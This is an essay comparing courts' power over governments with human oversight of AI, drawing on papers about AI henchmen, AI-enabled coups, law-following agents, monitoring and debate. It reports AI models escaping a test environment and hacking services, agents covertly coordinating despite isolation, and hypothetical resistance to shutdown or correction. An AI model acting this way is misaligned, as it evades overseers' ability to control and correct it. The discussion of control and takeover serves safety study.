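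ICC judges have reacted to American pressure in different ways. In April 2019, a week after the United States revoked the chief prosecutor's visa, they refused to authorise an investigation of war crimes in Afghanistan, including alleged torture by Americans. They agreed that there was enough evidence, but openly based their refusal on anticipated non-compliance, saying that governments were too unlikely to cooperate for the investigation to succeed. Appeals judges reversed the decision in 2020. In December 2025, when several of their colleagues were already under sanctions, a majority of the appeals judges rejected an Israeli challenge to the court's investigation in Gaza. The United States sanctioned two of those judges three days later.

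## Would the same mechanisms hold an AI system more capable than its overseers?

National and international courts need clerks, soldiers, lawyers and voters to act on their rulings. If perfectly obedient AI systems replaced many of these people, the ruler who controlled them would have much less reason to fear a court. An AI system that resisted correction would be a different problem. Its overseers would have to restrain something more capable than themselves, perhaps by the same means that let courts restrain governments.

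### When AI does the work of officials

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, imagine a government that has replaced many of its officials with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves instead of only answering questions. They call an agent an "AI henchman" if it is loyal to its boss and obeys the law only when breaking it would get the boss into trouble. An AI henchman would not face the prison, lawsuits or lost career that human officials risk when they break the law for a president.

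In one example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, and his eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages, which the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI agent, he may have nobody to sue. The relevant federal statute applies only to a "person", the state itself may be immune, and the medical staff may not be liable because they believed the note. The judges would be as independent as before, but they might have no defendant to hold liable. They could order the agent's superiors to prevent further abuses, but an AI henchman would still break the law whenever it could do so without exposing its superiors to contempt of court.

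Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply the same reasoning to seizing power. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to help. If AI systems could do all these people's work and obeyed a single leader, the leader would not have to persuade anybody. One of the paper's examples of refusal is the Saturday Night Massacre, when two officials alerted the public by refusing to carry out Nixon's order. If Nixon could have given the order to a loyal AI system, no refusal would have alerted the public.

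Suppose an illegal plan needs 20 officials to cooperate, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12%. If AI agents that never refuse replace 15 of them, that chance rises to 59%.

This protection can weaken even if nobody plans a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states treat their citizens fairly well partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service. Governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. If AI produced most of the economy's output and did most police and military work, every government would be in a similar position. Laws might also become too complicated for people to use in court if AI systems drafted and interpreted them.

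*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted AI progress. Governments could also choose to keep people in sensitive jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that competition between states will make this difficult, since a country that relies on human soldiers and administrators may fall behind one that doesn't.

AI could also make courts more effective. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that judges have never really been able to follow the technical work of expert agencies. During the Supreme Court's discussion of *Chevron*, a pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Judges therefore mostly check whether an agency followed the right procedure. They could examine the decision itself if AI could explain the technical record and identify the assumptions behind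 the decision.

US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo wants agencies to keep a dossier on the purpose, testing and versions of each system they use. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Such records might have helped in the Maryland deportation case, where the judge needed more than a year to find out why her order was failing. But the records would only help a court discover disobedience, and the court would still need somebody to act on what it found.

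### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, and that the law keep other agents out of sensitive government jobs. They draw on Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because it might punish him, and on H.L.A. Hart's description of people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct. They leave open whether an AI system can accept a rule in Hart's sense, but think developers can build one that behaves as if it did. They don't rule out banning AI from some government work, but they think governments may need AI agents to supervise other AI systems and to keep up with rival countries.

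AI agents that reliably followed court orders would give judges more power than they have ever had. An order could take effect in every office at once, and no agent would miss an alert on somebody's file. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could then change how every agent behaves, which is a much stronger version of the objection to universal injunctions. They suggest sending disputes about the law governing these agents to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

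Capturing a court would become more valuable too. Nayib Bukele's replacement judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, and agents that simply followed the courts would have treated that ruling as law. A human official might recognise that a court had been captured and hesitate to obey it. But if developers let agents disregard courts they considered illegitimate, the agents might also disregard a legitimate one.

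Even with honest courts, an agent must decide what the law requires. If it relies on its own legal reasoning, it may reach eccentric conclusions. If it predicts how a court would rule, it will have little evidence for the many rules that bind the executive but never come before a judge. It would also have to ignore some predictions, such as that somebody could bribe the judge or that the president would issue a pardon.

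Presidents also have the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require AI agents to refuse a president's interpretation. American officials have not settled the dispute between departmentalism and judicial supremacy in two centuries, but developers would have to give their agents some answer before deploying them. Davidson and colleagues describe a military that hurriedly trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. They also point out that an agent may not know enough to recognize an illegal order, and that its superiors can lie to it.

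Copies of one model, the trained system that runs an agent, are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose the 15 agents in the earlier example are identical copies that refuse or comply together. If the model refuses 90% of illegal orders, the plan's chance of success falls to 6%, half the chance with 20 human officials. If it refuses 10%, the chance is 53%, even though each copy is as likely to refuse as a human official. Using three independent models, each with a 10% chance of refusing, would lower the chance to 43%. This supports Davidson and colleagues' recommendation that armed forces buy AI from several providers.

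The legal part of the proposal may be easier than the technical part. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds an analogue in Spanish law for the proposal's main innovation, which is to give AI agents legal duties without legal personhood. It is much harder to establish that an agent will refuse to break the law. Davidson and colleagues warn that a company's leaders could build systems that appear to follow the law but secretly serve one person, and that auditors might not be able to tell. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records their ideas without claiming that they agreed.

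### What would a stronger AI system need from people?

An AI system more capable than its overseers would be the stronger party, and a company or regulator would have to correct it. All four explanations of why governments obey courts depend on the government needing something that others can withhold, now or later.

An elected leader needs voters' support. An AI system doesn't stand for election, but its developer needs customers, investors and the government's permission to operate. The public can therefore influence the system through its developer for as long as the developer controls it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company then paused part of its training, and that some of its largest planned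 training runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI had safety reasons to pause regardless of public opinion, so the pause is only weak evidence that public pressure works.

If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, public pressure will weaken as the economy comes to depend less on human workers. The best reply is that people will still control things AI needs. O'Keefe and colleagues note that advanced AI runs on specialised chips, usually in large data centres, and that these chips are easy to detect and come from a concentrated supply chain. A public determined to stop an AI system would have a lot to withhold, at least until machines could build and run the data centres themselves.

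People also have to act together. Suppose several companies are developing a risky kind of system. A company loses 4 on average if it continues, because of the risk of an accident. It loses 2 if it pauses and its rivals do too, but 6 if it pauses alone. It should pause only if it thinks its rivals are more than 50% likely to pause. A public warning from a trusted evaluator could raise that chance, just as a court ruling can lead citizens to expect that others will resist. A model openly refusing to shut down would be an even clearer signal. A slow loss of control might never produce such a signal, and each incident could look too small to organise around, like each of the hundreds of broken habeas orders.

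AI agents may be better at coordinating than the people who oversee them. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had meant its agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and developed conventions for assigning work, vetoing plans and telling each other to stop. Some risked failing their own tasks to help a joint project. Overseers could try to use coordination to their advantage, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments use agents that refuse to deal with any agent that can't be verified to follow the law.

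Insurance theory applies only to a party that expects to lose power. Today's models are like a permanent opposition, because their developers can change or replace them at any time. If they have lasting interests, which is uncertain, they would benefit from rules that protected those interests. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that giving AI systems some private legal rights would encourage them to cooperate with humans.

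A system's reasons to keep such a bargain could disappear once it became strong enough to do without protection, just as parties that create a strong court while they are unsure of winning can regret it after a landslide. The bargain would be more stable if there were several AI systems of similar strength, because each might want neutral rules to protect it from the others. But they could also agree on rules that left humans out.

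The explanation based on subordinates applies least well to AI. A president needs other people to carry out an order, and some of them may refuse. A capable AI system could use copies of itself. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. If the system tried to resist its overseers, its copies would be unlikely to refuse to take part, as Elliot Richardson did when given an order he opposed. For now, AI systems still need people to run the data centres and do most physical work. Developers can also assign a different, more trusted model to watch the stronger one, which O'Keefe and colleagues count among the most promising safety proposals. This model would be somewhat like a marshal who answered only to the court, but a weaker model might not understand what the stronger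 one was doing.

### Training a model to accept correction

Officials also obey courts because they think they should. Developers try to train a similar attitude into their models, which is the nearest parallel between courts and the overseers of AI. Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution* in January 2026 and uses it to train its Claude models. Under it, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic wants this because its models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A conscientious official might obey a ruling he disagrees with for much the same reason.

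Developers have a big advantage over courts. Judges have to work with the officials a president appoints, and can do little about what those officials believe. A developer can shape a model's behaviour directly and test it many times before anyone relies on it. If this kind of training works, it could constrain the system even if every other mechanism failed, because it doesn't depend on the system needing anything from its overseers.

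But a model still has to interpret what its developer wrote. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares models with judges instead of officials, because models and judges both have to apply general language to situations its authors didn't foresee. A model that accepts "appropriate" oversight must decide which oversight is appropriate. The White House's promise to obey "lawful" rulings has the same weakness. Anthropic could hardly omit "appropriate", though, because a model that accepted correction from anybody would also accept it from a thief or the leader of a coup.

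Developers also have difficulty telling whether the training has worked. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it has produced something like Holmes's bad man, which obeys only when disobedience would fail. Such a model will pass every test in which disobedience couldn't succeed, so developers will learn nothing from those tests. But if the model passes three tests in which a bad man would disobey half the time, the chance that it is one falls from 20% to 3%. Developers therefore learn most from tests in which the model seems to have a real opportunity to disobey, and these are the hardest to create safely.

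Limited capability causes a problem similar to the selection effect in compliance rates. A model that has never been able to get away with defiance may have an excellent compliance record, but that record is poor evidence of how a more capable model would behave.

### Force without understanding

Overseers of AI can currently switch a system off and retrain it, a power no court has had over a government. OpenAI used part of this power when it paused training after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains that the company keeps models in isolated environments during research and closely monitors them once its staff start using them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built the system so that the models stop even if it fails.

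OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Courts usually act after a government has started something, which is why work on the White House ballroom could continue while judges argued about it. If a developer has to justify each step in advance, delay favours safety because the training can't continue until the justification is ready.

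But the power to stop a model belongs to its developer, and an outside overseer may have no more force than a court. A regulator that ordered a company to halt a profitable system would, like a court, have to get a powerful institution to obey. Davidson and colleagues worry especially about the people who run AI companies, who could use the systems they control to seize power. Even an honest developer has to notice a problem before it can intervene, and it may hesitate if stopping the model would be expensive.

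The comparison with courts is most misleading on this question. Judges have much less force than a government, but they can usually understand what officials did if they can get the evidence. Overseers of AI may not understand what the system is doing, even if they have plenty of force. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people can question human officials, whereas an AI system's decisions may be too complex for people to review without help from more AI. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise expect that, as systems become more capable, people will need AI help to judge reliably whether a system's actions are desirable.

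Courts get much of their information from opponents who want to expose each other's mistakes. In the Maryland case, the government learned from opposing lawyers that it had deported E.L.A. a second time. An AI system has no natural opponent, but developers can create one. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who may know less than either of them. Ali cites research finding that whether debate works better than a single AI adviser depends on the task and on how much less the judge knows than the debaters. Like a trial, debate can fail if both sides have a reason to hide the same fact.

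### Court-like review of AI

Courts already review some decisions that governments make with AI. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026) describes a woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm. She could no longer afford to stay in her family home. A federal court ruled for her because nobody had explained which factors the algorithm used or how it reached its result in her case.

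Katyal wants to build this kind of review into AI systems. In a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), Justice Harlan Stone suggested that courts should look more closely at laws that target "discrete and insular minorities", because ordinary politics may not protect them. Katyal argues that people missing from an AI system's training data are in a similar position. A judicial or quasi-judicial body could examine the measures a system uses and recommend against adopting them if they treated some groups unequally. This would help with biased systems that nobody has examined properly, but the body would depend on others to act on its recommendations.

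Human reviewers could not keep up with millions of AI decisions, so AI systems would probably have to do much of the reviewing. Ali tested how much power to give these AI reviewers. In each of 96 tasks, an AI agent proposed one of seven policies. It was supposed to choose the best policy for everyone among those that satisfied a rule protecting one group. A second AI model reviewed the proposal.

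Ali compared two rules for using the same review. Under "broad override", the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the proposal. Under an "evidence gate", the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the reviewer proved that the proposal broke the protective rule and the recommendation did not. A computer program checked the proof. The gate works rather like judicial review, in which judges can set aside an unlawful decision but not one they merely think unwise.

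Ali used two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and repeated the experiment with 96 tasks about choosing public projects. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the final decision was the best one under the evidence gate than under broad override.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Proposal was already best | Proposal broke the rule | Proposal was allowed but not best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
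| Policies | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policies | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Public projects | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Public projects | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

With broad power, each reviewer replaced 85 of the 96 correct policy proposals with worse ones. The evidence gate prevented all of this, and did almost as well as broad power when a proposal broke the rule. But it stopped reviewers from improving lawful but mediocre proposals, which they did well with broad power in the public projects tasks. Whether the gate is better than broad power therefore depends on how good the original decisions are. Leaving aside proposals that broke the rule, the gate did better in the policy tasks if more than 2% to 7% of proposals were already correct. In the public projects tasks, the threshold was 46% to 68%, depending on the model.

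Perhaps broad override did badly because the reviewer always had to make a recommendation. Ali therefore ran another test in which the reviewer could keep the proposal, replace it or refer the problem elsewhere. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced every correct proposal with a worse one. Neither model referred any case elsewhere. A reviewer's restraint apparently depends heavily on which model is reviewing, so limiting what a reviewer can do seems safer than relying on its judgment.

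The experiment is small, and it is artificial because real disputes rarely have seven options and a provably correct answer. A gate can enforce only the rule its designers wrote, so a badly chosen rule would reliably protect bad decisions. Most importantly, the software carried out the reviewer's ruling automatically, so the original agent never had a chance to disobey. Ali's results can help in deciding how much authority to give a reviewer, but they don't show whether the agent would have obeyed.
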